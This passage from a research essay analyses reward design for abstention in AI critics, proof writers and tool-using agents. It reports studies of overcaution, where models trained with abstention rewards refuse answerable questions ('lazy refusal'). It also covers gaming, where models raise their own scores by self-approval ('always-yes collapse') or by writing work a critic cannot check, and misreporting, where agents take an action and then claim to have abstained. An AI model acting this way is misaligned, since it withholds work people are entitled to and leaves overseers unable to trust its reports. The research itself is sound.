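On one set of questions, four of the six runs that trained Qwen2.5-7B with the answer key ended in total abstention. Before training, the model had scored 50.7 on similar questions, so it had almost nothing to gain by answering them. This is consistent with Che and colleagues' explanation, although Yue and Vance did not test it.

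Models also learned to abstain on whole categories of questions they could answer. One strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. On questions not used in training, Llama-3.1-8B then refused to name 98% of the capitals of former states it had been able to name. When the researchers prevented it from saying "I don't know", it named 94% of them correctly. With a more lenient grader, the refusal rate was 5%, and changing only those 12 judgements by hand raised it to 90%.

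The problem did not show up in overall accuracy or abstention rates. Models trained by strict judges and models trained with random rejections refused about the same number of questions they could answer, but under strict judges these refusals were concentrated in the categories the judge doubted.

The same could happen to a critic if another model, a meta-verifier, grades its work. Suppose the meta-verifier kept rejecting correct verdicts about time zones. The critic might stop giving verdicts on any code that handles time zones, while its overall coverage and accuracy looked normal.

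### Applying the result to critics

The collapse results so far come from models that answer questions. For a critic that chooses between "correct" and "incorrect", a penalty of 1 for a wrong verdict means that the verdict more likely to be right always earns at least as much on average as abstaining. A developer who wants such a critic to abstain needs a larger penalty, which also makes it more likely that the critic will lose points overall if it never abstains.

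As an invented example, suppose a critic judges half of its cases with 95% accuracy and the other half with 55%. Its average reward per case would be:

| Penalty for a wrong verdict | Abstention threshold | Judging every case | Abstaining on the hard half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.375 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 75% | 0 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 80% | −0.25 | 0.375 |

When the penalty is between 1.22 and 3, a critic scores highest by abstaining on the hard half, even though judging everything still earns points on average. Above 3, judging everything loses points on average. At a penalty of 4, selective abstention is still the best policy, but a critic that has not learned to tell the two halves apart would score higher by abstaining on everything than by judging everything.

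A developer could estimate this range before training by measuring the critic's accuracy on easy and hard cases, but the range would no longer be safe if the cases became harder during training. Critics also don't always choose the likelier verdict. In Xi and colleagues' test on unfamiliar science problems, several critics were right only 21% to 23% of the time. At 22% accuracy, a critic would lose 0.56 points per verdict on average, even with a penalty of 1.

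By Che and colleagues' formula, GRPO's change to the penalty might keep a two-way critic from abstaining every time. If verdicts became rare, the effective penalty would fall to 1, and any verdict with a better than even chance of being right would again be worth giving. But this would also encourage the critic to give some of the uncertain verdicts that the larger penalty was meant to prevent. Nobody seems to have tested this.

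A critic that writes findings abstains completely by reporting nothing. With the earlier rewards of 9 for reporting a real flaw and −4 for a false alarm, a critic would lose about 3 points per finding on average if it started training with the 7.23% precision that Claude Code had in OpenCodeReview's test. It could reduce this loss most quickly by reporting less of everything, including real flaws.

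### A code critic that learned to approve

Bottman and Oblomkov ran the closest available test on critics. They trained two small models, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and Phi-3.5-mini, to check short Python functions, half of which contained a planted bug. The critic could call a function correct and receive a fixed reward, with no check on whether the function was correct. Or it could call the function buggy and supply an input meant to make the function fail. This earned a larger reward if the function did fail on that input, and nothing otherwise.

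This critic could not abstain, but approving a buggy function was much like staying silent, because the critic earned a guaranteed reward without having to justify its approval. Tests would have exposed the planted bugs, but the researchers chose not to run them on approved functions, to simulate bugs that tests miss.

Before reinforcement learning, about 70% of the models' proposed failing inputs did trigger a bug. The table shows the results as the researchers raised the expected reward for reporting a bug relative to the reward for approval. They ran each setting once per model.

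| Expected reward for reporting a bug, relative to approval | Result after training |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | Both models reported at most 3% of the bugs |
| 1.25 | Reports fell almost to zero, then were still recovering when training ended |
| 2 | Both models called correct functions correct about as often as before training |
| 3 | The models reported 93% and 87% of the bugs, but called only 45% and 52% of correct functions correct |

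The temporary fall at 1.25 is surprising, because reporting a bug already had the higher expected reward. Bottman and Oblomkov traced the fall to the correct functions in the training set. Learning to approve correct functions also made the critic more likely to approve buggy ones. When they trained Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on buggy functions alone, it reported 92% of the bugs after ten updates, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But after 30 updates it called every correct function buggy.

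This result supports Che and colleagues' claim that rewards for one group of cases can change a model's behaviour on another, and extends that claim to critics. It also shows that the effect works in both directions, since too large a reward for reporting bugs made the critics reject correct code.

Bottman and Oblomkov also checked whether collapsed models had lost the ability to tell true cases from false ones. On the logic task, they trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged afterwards. In ten collapsed models, the classifier still ranked a true case above a false one 92% to 99% of the time, so the models could still make the distinction but had stopped reporting it. The researchers did not report this check for the code critics.

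### The experiment that would settle the question

There appears to be no published study that trained a critic with a reward for abstaining and then measured whether it abstained on the right cases. The work that comes closest differs in important ways:

- *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge to decide whether a computer-using agent has completed its task. An unresolved verdict earns the lowest possible reward.
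- *Veri-R1* (2025) trains a model to check factual claims, with "not enough information" as one of three labels. This label is the right answer when the evidence is insufficient, so it doesn't tell us whether the critic can recognise the limits of its own ability.
- *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) trains a critic to prefer answers that abstain when the documents don't contain the answer. The critic learns when other models should abstain, not when it should.

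Developers have tested confidence-based methods on critics more directly. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) used the Brier score to train a small classifier that estimates a judge's confidence from its internal activity, much as Che and colleagues did with answers. Its estimates were better calibrated than those obtained by asking the judge for its confidence or sampling several judgements. *JEV-as-a-Judge* fixed its threshold in advance and still beat GPT-6 by 0.9 percentage points on 1,610 new pairs of answers, at 41% of the cost. But its confidence was less useful on pairs designed to mislead through style. Nobody has compared confidence-based methods with abstention rewards on the same critic, so these results don't show that abstention rewards would do worse.

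A fair comparison would start several training runs from the same critic and use the same code changes, for which the correct verdicts are known. One version would be rewarded only for correct verdicts. Two others could also abstain, with different penalties for a wrong verdict, such as 1.5 and 4. A fourth would always give a verdict and be rewarded for both correctness and honest confidence. Researchers would then compare error rates at equal coverage, setting thresholds on the versions that always give a verdict.

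The number of errors in the verdicts a critic still gives can show whether it recognises doubt or merely stays silent more often. In the invented example, the critic would make 2.5 errors in 50 verdicts if it withheld exactly the hard half of its cases, but 12.5 if it withheld half at random.

The researchers should also include the untrained critic with a threshold, since abstention training might only reproduce doubt that the critic already had. They would need to test it both with and without the option to abstain, because *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an extra option can make models abstain on questions they can answer.

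The researchers could investigate why a version abstained by forcing it to give verdicts on the cases it had left undecided. If most of those verdicts were right, it had been withholding judgements it could make. They could also repeat the training without rewards from the hard cases, as Che and colleagues did, to see whether those cases had caused the abstentions. Separate results for each kind of code would show whether the critic was abstaining on a whole category.

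A version that abstained on everything would have no verdicts to compare, but the researchers could rank its cases by the tiny probability it gave to answering and force a verdict on the top half. About 2.5 errors in 50 would mean the critic could still recognise doubt and had only become unwilling to answer. If it made about 12.5, its abstentions carried no information about doubt. Each version would need several runs, because chance can decide the outcome near the point of collapse. In one of Bottman and Oblomkov's settings on the logic task, one of two otherwise identical runs collapsed and the other recovered.

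## Rewarding a model for continued work and for admitting doubt

Some models both produce work and report what is wrong with it. The reward for admitting faults can then compete with the reward for fixing them. If the reward for admitting faults is too small, the model will claim success, and if it is too large, the model may stop trying. Developers face a similar problem when a separate critic cannot reach a verdict, because they still have to decide what reward to give the generator.

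### A proof writer that grades itself

Shao and colleagues noticed that when a model wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even if their separate critic easily found flaws. They therefore trained the proof writer to produce a proof, an analysis of its faults and a self-score of 0, 0.5 or 1. The instructions told it that presenting unresolved faults was acceptable and that the worst response was a wrong proof with a false claim of correctness. For a response in the right format, the reward was

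0.76s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × R_meta,

where s is the critic's score for the proof, s′ is the writer's self-score, and R_meta is the meta-verification rating of the writer's analysis. The table assumes that R_meta is 1.

| Critic's score for the proof | Self-score of 0 | Self-score of 0.5 | Self-score of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 1 |

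A worthless proof earns a reward of 0 if the writer calls it perfect and 0.24 if the writer admits it is worthless. A perfect proof that the writer calls perfect earns 1.

The 0.24 reward for admitting failure gives the writer no incentive to stop early. Suppose its draft is worthless, but further work has a chance q of turning it into a perfect proof. Stopping and admitting failure earns 0.24. Continuing earns 1 if it succeeds and 0.24 if it fails, since the writer can still admit failure afterwards. The average reward for continuing is therefore 0.24 + 0.76q, which is never less than the reward for stopping.

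This depends on the proof having more weight than the self-assessment. A writer that deliberately produces a worthless proof can easily assess it correctly, which guarantees a reward of 0.24. Suppose an honest attempt is perfect with probability q and otherwise worthless, and the writer cannot tell which. If q is below 50%, the writer does best to give itself a score of 0, and the attempt earns an average of 0.76q + 0.24(1 − q), or 0.24 + 0.52q, which is more than 0.24 for any q above 0. If the weights were swapped, the deliberately worthless proof would earn 0.76, and an honest attempt would earn more on average only if q were above 76%.

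However, like the critic's own score reward, this one gives the writer no reason to express uncertainty. A self-score of 1 adds 0.24q on average, a self-score of 0 adds 0.24(1 − q), and a self-score of 0.5 adds 0.12 either way, so one of the extreme scores does at least as well as 0.5. The middle score gives the highest average reward only when neither extreme is more than 50% likely to be correct, for example when the proof probably has minor errors.

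Squaring the gap between the scores, as the Brier score does, would change this. A self-score of 0.5 would then add 0.18 and would be the best choice whenever q was between 25% and 75%. But the writer would use 0.5 for both "minor errors" and "I cannot tell", so a separate probability would be clearer.

The reward also depends on which flaws the critic detects. If the critic misses a fatal flaw, a writer that admits it with a self-score of 0 earns 0.76, while one that calls the proof perfect earns 1. Even if a meta-verifier confirmed the flaw, the writer that admitted it would still earn 0.76, because the meta-verifier's term is multiplied by the score term, which is zero.

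Shao and colleagues had the trained writer refine 32 proofs of each problem on the shortlist for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The proofs it scored highest were significantly better than average, although the grader was the same critic used in training. In a larger search assessed by experts, when the writer had not fully solved a problem, it typically identified the real flaws in its proof. The researchers did not report results for a writer trained without the 0.24 term, so that term's contribution is unknown.

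### Rewarding a separate confession

In late 2025, OpenAI tested a method that rewards a model's honesty separately from its work. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest*, the model answers the user and then writes a confession about how well it followed its instructions, whether it cut corners and what it was uncertain about. The confession is judged only on honesty. The Decoder reports that an honest confession earns a reward even if the original answer was deceptive. ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* concludes that such reports can help detect misbehaviour. All three sources are second-hand accounts.

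According to the newsletter, OpenAI does not train the model on the task in the rounds that reward confessions. The model therefore has no reason to do the task badly to have something easy to confess, and the designer does not need to balance two weights, which the proof writer's reward requires. The model can also describe doubts in a confession that it could not express with a score of 0, 0.5 or 1.

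Confessions can miss errors, because a model that doesn't know its answer is wrong can honestly report that it found no faults. A model could also earn the reward for honesty by concealing faults that whoever judges the confession cannot detect. The incentive to confess would also weaken if developers used confessions to reduce the reward for the original answer.

### When refusing is easier than searching

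Admitting doubt conflicts more directly with continued work when a model can do it instead of working. A search agent, a model that looks up documents over several steps before answering, can skip every step by refusing at once. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) call this "lazy refusal" in *To Answer or to Abstain*.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions that require several facts, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They began some runs with reinforcement learning, and in others they first trained the model to imitate 5,000 searches by a stronger model. They compared fixed rewards for refusing to answer with their own method, AWA-RL, which varies that reward. The table gives averages over three sets of questions.

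| Training before reinforcement learning | Reward for refusing | Right answers | Refusals | Accuracy when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 50.0% |
| None | 0.05 | 0% | 99.9% | 0% |
| None | AWA-RL, courage 0.2 | 45.9% | 24.6% | 59.1% |
| Imitation | 0 | 55.2% | 1.2% | 55.9% |
| Imitation | 0.2 | 48.8% | 23.9% | 64.9% |
| Imitation | AWA-RL, courage 0.25 | 50.9% | 22.5% | 66.4% |
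| Imitation | AWA-RL, courage 0.2 | 52.9% | 19.2% | 66.2% |

A reward of 0.05 for refusing should make refusal the better choice only when the chance of a right answer is below 5%. But the model that had no imitation training in how to search refused almost everything.

GRPO may be part of the reason. Suppose seven responses in a group are wrong and one is a refusal. GRPO divides by the spread of the group's rewards, so the refusal gets the same credit whether its reward is 0.05 or 0.5, and as much as a right answer would have got in its place. While the model is still bad at searching, many groups contain no right answers, so even a tiny reward for refusing has a large effect.

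AWA-RL estimates the model's chance p of answering each question correctly before training begins. It treats any estimate below 5% as 5%, then sets a starting reward for refusing of

1 − p^γ,

where γ, the "courage" factor, is between 0 and 1. For a question with a 10% chance of success, this reward is 0.9 if γ is 1 and 0.37 if γ is 0.2. Lowering γ from 1 to 0.2 also lowers the success rate at which attempting and refusing pay equally, from 50% to about 25%.

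AWA-RL then compares the number of refusals in each batch with the number predicted by the estimates. If the prediction is 20% and the model refuses 60% of the time, a refusal that would have earned 0.37 earns −0.32, less than a wrong answer. If the model refuses too rarely, the reward for refusing rises. This correction has to act early, because a group in which every response is a refusal gives GRPO no training signal.

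The correction seems to have prevented total abstention. After imitation training, fixed rewards no longer caused a collapse, and the correction's advantage over them was smaller. A fixed reward of 0.2 and AWA-RL with a courage of 0.25 led to similar refusal rates, but the model trained with AWA-RL was 1.5 percentage points more accurate on the questions it answered. The study used one 7-billion-parameter model and did not train critics.

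Adding unanswerable questions to the training data was a less reliable remedy. When they made up 30% of the training questions, the model without imitation training refused 52.2% of test questions, but the model with imitation training refused only 1.8%.

### Quitting partway through

A model may also start work that later looks unlikely to succeed. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) assign a reward of 1 to a right final answer, 0 to a wrong one, and a fixed value r to quitting at any point in the reasoning. The model quits when its estimated chance of finishing correctly falls below r. The researchers trained a small probe on the language model's internal activity to predict whether each unfinished solution would end in a right answer. They did not train the language model itself to quit.

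On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, Phi-3 solved 16% of problems when it finished every attempt. When the threshold made it quit 90% of the time, it was right on 64% of the rest. The best method that decided before starting, or at a fixed point, whether to quit reached 34%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best alternative.

Despite these gains, both models would solve far fewer problems. Out of 100, Phi-3 would solve about 6 instead of 16, and Qwen about 9 instead of 43. Quitting this often is worthwhile only if each abandoned problem is valuable enough to whoever takes it over. For Phi-3, the average reward is 0.9r + 0.064, which exceeds 0.16 when r is above about 0.11. For Qwen, r has to be above about 0.38.

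Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates, their rule never does worse than always finishing. But it can make a model quit too soon. Suppose quitting earns 0.5 and the current chance of success is 40%, so the model quits under the rule. If one more step would reveal with equal probability that the chance is 0% or 80%, the model could take that step and quit only if the chance is 0%. It would then earn 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65 on average. The researchers acknowledge that waiting can help in this way when an unpromising solution recovers.

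A critic could use the same rule to abandon a check that was going nowhere, but the experiments covered only generators.

### Stopping before an irreversible action

An agent that uses tools may do harm before it admits doubt. For example, an agent asked to cancel a flight and book a later one should check that the later flight has seats before it cancels anything. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can tell when not to go ahead, using 263 pairs of tasks. The agent should complete one task in each pair. The other task is the same except for one change, such as missing information or a failed tool, that makes it wrong to go ahead. The agent has to get both tasks in a pair right, so one that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

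Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 17 models, getting 59.5% of pairs right, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.4%. On average, the models correctly acted 80.6% of the time and correctly abstained 59.1% of the time. A model that completed one task in a pair was no more likely to abstain on the other (the correlation averaged −0.10), so rewarding an agent for completing tasks probably won't teach it when to stop.

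The tasks on which agents should have abstained ended as follows:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Stopped and said so | 59.9% |
| Stopped without clearly saying so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Acted, then claimed to have abstained | 2.6% |

In 98 of the 115 runs in the last group, a judge that read only the final message would have given the agent credit for abstaining, although its tool calls showed that it had already taken the action. A reward for abstaining therefore has to depend on what the agent did as well as what it said. Confessing afterwards would help a supervisor discover the damage, but it would not restore the cancelled flight.

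Agents also often ignored evidence they had already found. When the reason to stop appeared only during the task, 74% of the failures came after a tool had returned that information. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, but a developer could also use similar pairs in training so that the model could not earn the full reward by always acting or always stopping.

### What undecided work should earn

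When a separate critic says "I cannot tell", the developer must decide how much reward the generator gets. Suppose work that passes earns 1, work that fails earns 0 and undecided work earns u. Checkable work that passes with probability p earns p on average, so if p is below u, the generator can earn more by writing something the critic cannot check. In the discount-code example, it could move the expiry rule into an outside service that the critic cannot access. If u is 0.5 and the checkable version has a 30% chance of passing, this would raise the generator's expected reward from 0.3 to 0.5.

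Setting u to 0 removes this incentive but treats sound work as a failure when it is hard to check. That may be acceptable when clarity matters, since it encourages the generator to include tests and explanations. But it discourages correct work on subjects the critic doesn't understand.

Another option is to drop the undecided cases. Suppose GRPO samples eight responses, of which two pass, four fail and two are undecided. Without division by the spread, the credits are:

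| Treatment of undecided work | Pass | Fail | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of 0 | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Reward of 0.5 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| Dropped | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 |

When undecided responses are dropped, the credits for the decided ones average zero, so the generator gains nothing by making all of its work harder to check. It can still gain by making only its weakest attempts harder to check, because those then get a credit of 0 instead of −0.33. Dropping an undecided response has the same effect as setting u to the pass rate of the decided responses.

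Shao and colleagues also drop undecided proofs, but only when they label proofs for training the critic. The critic analyses each proof several times. An analysis that reports a flaw counts as confirmed only if most of its meta-verification checks agree with it. The proof gets the lowest score any analysis gave it if enough confirmed analyses agree on that score, and it gets a 1 if no check confirms any flaw. The researchers discard the remaining proofs or send them to experts.

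Discarding proofs at this stage removes difficult cases from the critic's training data, including some that might have taught it when to doubt its own judgement. It does not reward the proof writer for being unclear, because the writer's reward always uses a score from the critic. Sending the difficult proofs to experts keeps them in the data but takes the experts' time. In the last two rounds of training, automatic labels replaced human ones entirely.

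### Correcting for a critic's mistakes

A critic that always gives a verdict may still be unreliable, and the developer can allow for its errors in the generator's reward. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, assume that a critic accepts wrong work at a rate a and rejects right work at a rate b. One of their corrections replaces the observed reward R, which is 1 or 0, with

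(R − a) / (1 − a − b).

Suppose the critic accepts 10% of wrong work (a) and rejects 20% of right work (b). An acceptance then earns 1.29 and a rejection earns −0.14. Right work earns 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, or 1 on average, and wrong work earns 0 on average, the same as with a perfect critic.

GRPO would cancel this correction because it subtracts the group's average and divides by the spread, which turns 1.29 and −0.14 back into the credits that 1 and 0 would have produced. Cai and colleagues therefore use the corrected values directly as credits. They also propose a version that needs only b, in which an accepted answer gets a credit of b (here 0.2) and a rejected one gets b − 1 (here −0.8). The credit then averages 0 for correct answers and −0.7 for wrong ones, so training still moves the generator in the right direction.

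The researchers estimated b by having a small language model recheck a sample of the answers that a simple rule-based checker had rejected. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B as the generator, average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems was 41.1% after training on the simple checker's verdicts and 43.1% with the correction. Using the small model only to overturn the checker's rejections gave 39.3%, possibly because the small model made mistakes of its own.

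The formulas assume that error rates don't depend on what the generator writes. Cai and colleagues tested a case where this assumption fails by artificially making errors more common for certain answer formats. A 1.5-billion-parameter generator scored 20.3% before training, 17.6% after training without a correction, and 31.9% after training with the version of the correction that needs only b. But they did not test a generator that deliberately sought out the critic's weak points.

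The corrections don't account for abstentions, but sampling could help with these too. A developer could have an expert check a random fifth of the cases the critic leaves undecided, give a reward of 5 for correct work, and give every other undecided case 0. If undecided work has a 30% chance of being right, it earns 0.2 × 0.3 × 5 = 0.3 on average, the same as if the expert checked every case. The generator would then gain nothing by producing work the critic can't decide on. However, the rewards would vary widely between cases, and GRPO would distort them by dividing by their standard deviation.

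### Models that learn to approve their own work

The critic's doubt is harder to preserve if training also changes the critic. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) studies a single model that follows instructions and then checks its own responses against a list of requirements. Its reward depends on the share of requirements it judges it has met, so it can raise the reward by writing better responses or by judging them more leniently.

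Without safeguards, the model took the easier route. Its score on IFEval, a test of instruction following with exact automatic checks, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 training steps. Dash and colleagues call this "always-yes collapse". Shao and colleagues' proof writer did not have this incentive because a separate critic supplied its reward, so calling a bad proof perfect did not raise its score.

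To prevent the collapse, Dash and colleagues also trained the model on requirements with known answers and on its own confident judgements of its responses. In their best run, the model judged each requirement eight times. Six or more approvals counted as a pass and three or fewer as a fail. If there were four or five, the generator's reward treated the requirement as unmet, so u was 0, but the researchers did not use those split votes as labels to train the model's judgements. A further penalty discouraged approvals in any response that failed at least one requirement.

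This version reached 77.0% after 100 steps. The penalty had to be small because a large one can suppress correct approvals, since an imperfect response may still meet most of its requirements. In an earlier version with three judgements per requirement, lowering the penalty's weight from 0.5 to 0.1 raised the score from 74.8% to 75.6%.

A separate critic seems to work better. With GPT-OSS-120B as the critic, the model reached 85.0%, although it trained for 500 steps. Another run used a fixed copy of the original model as the critic, so the critic could not become more lenient. The score after 200 steps was 73.8%, no better than before training. The original model's judgements were therefore too poor to improve the model much, even when the critic stayed fixed.

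### Abstentions that explain what is missing

An undecided case doesn't have to end with a reward if the critic can explain how to settle it. In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained specialised models in an online shopping company's assistant to explain why they could not handle a request. A coordinating model sends each request to one of these specialists. Instead of guessing, the specialist can reply that the request is ambiguous, that information is missing, that it lacks the capability, or that another specialist should handle it. It also gives details, such as which information it needs, so the coordinator can ask the user or send the request elsewhere.

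The share of responses that passed the researchers' checks rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. The specialists learned from examples rather than from a reward, and their task was to answer requests, not to criticise work. The language model that judged whether their responses were correct agreed with human experts 88.3% of the time. For about 12% of the test requests, the correct response was to abstain, so better abstention alone could explain most or all of the gain.

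A critic could use similar categories. If it could not open the file with the server's time zone, it would report the file as missing, and the generator would have to supply it or write a test. The generator would get no reward for the undecided change until then, so it would not gain by leaving the change unclear.

The explanation would also give the developer something to reward. The system could supply the missing file and ask for a new verdict, then reward the critic's request only if the critic had been unable to decide without the file and gave the right verdict with it. To stop the critic from pretending to need files, the developer could compare its verdicts with and without each one. The critic would earn no reward for requesting an irrelevant file or for merely saying it was unsure.
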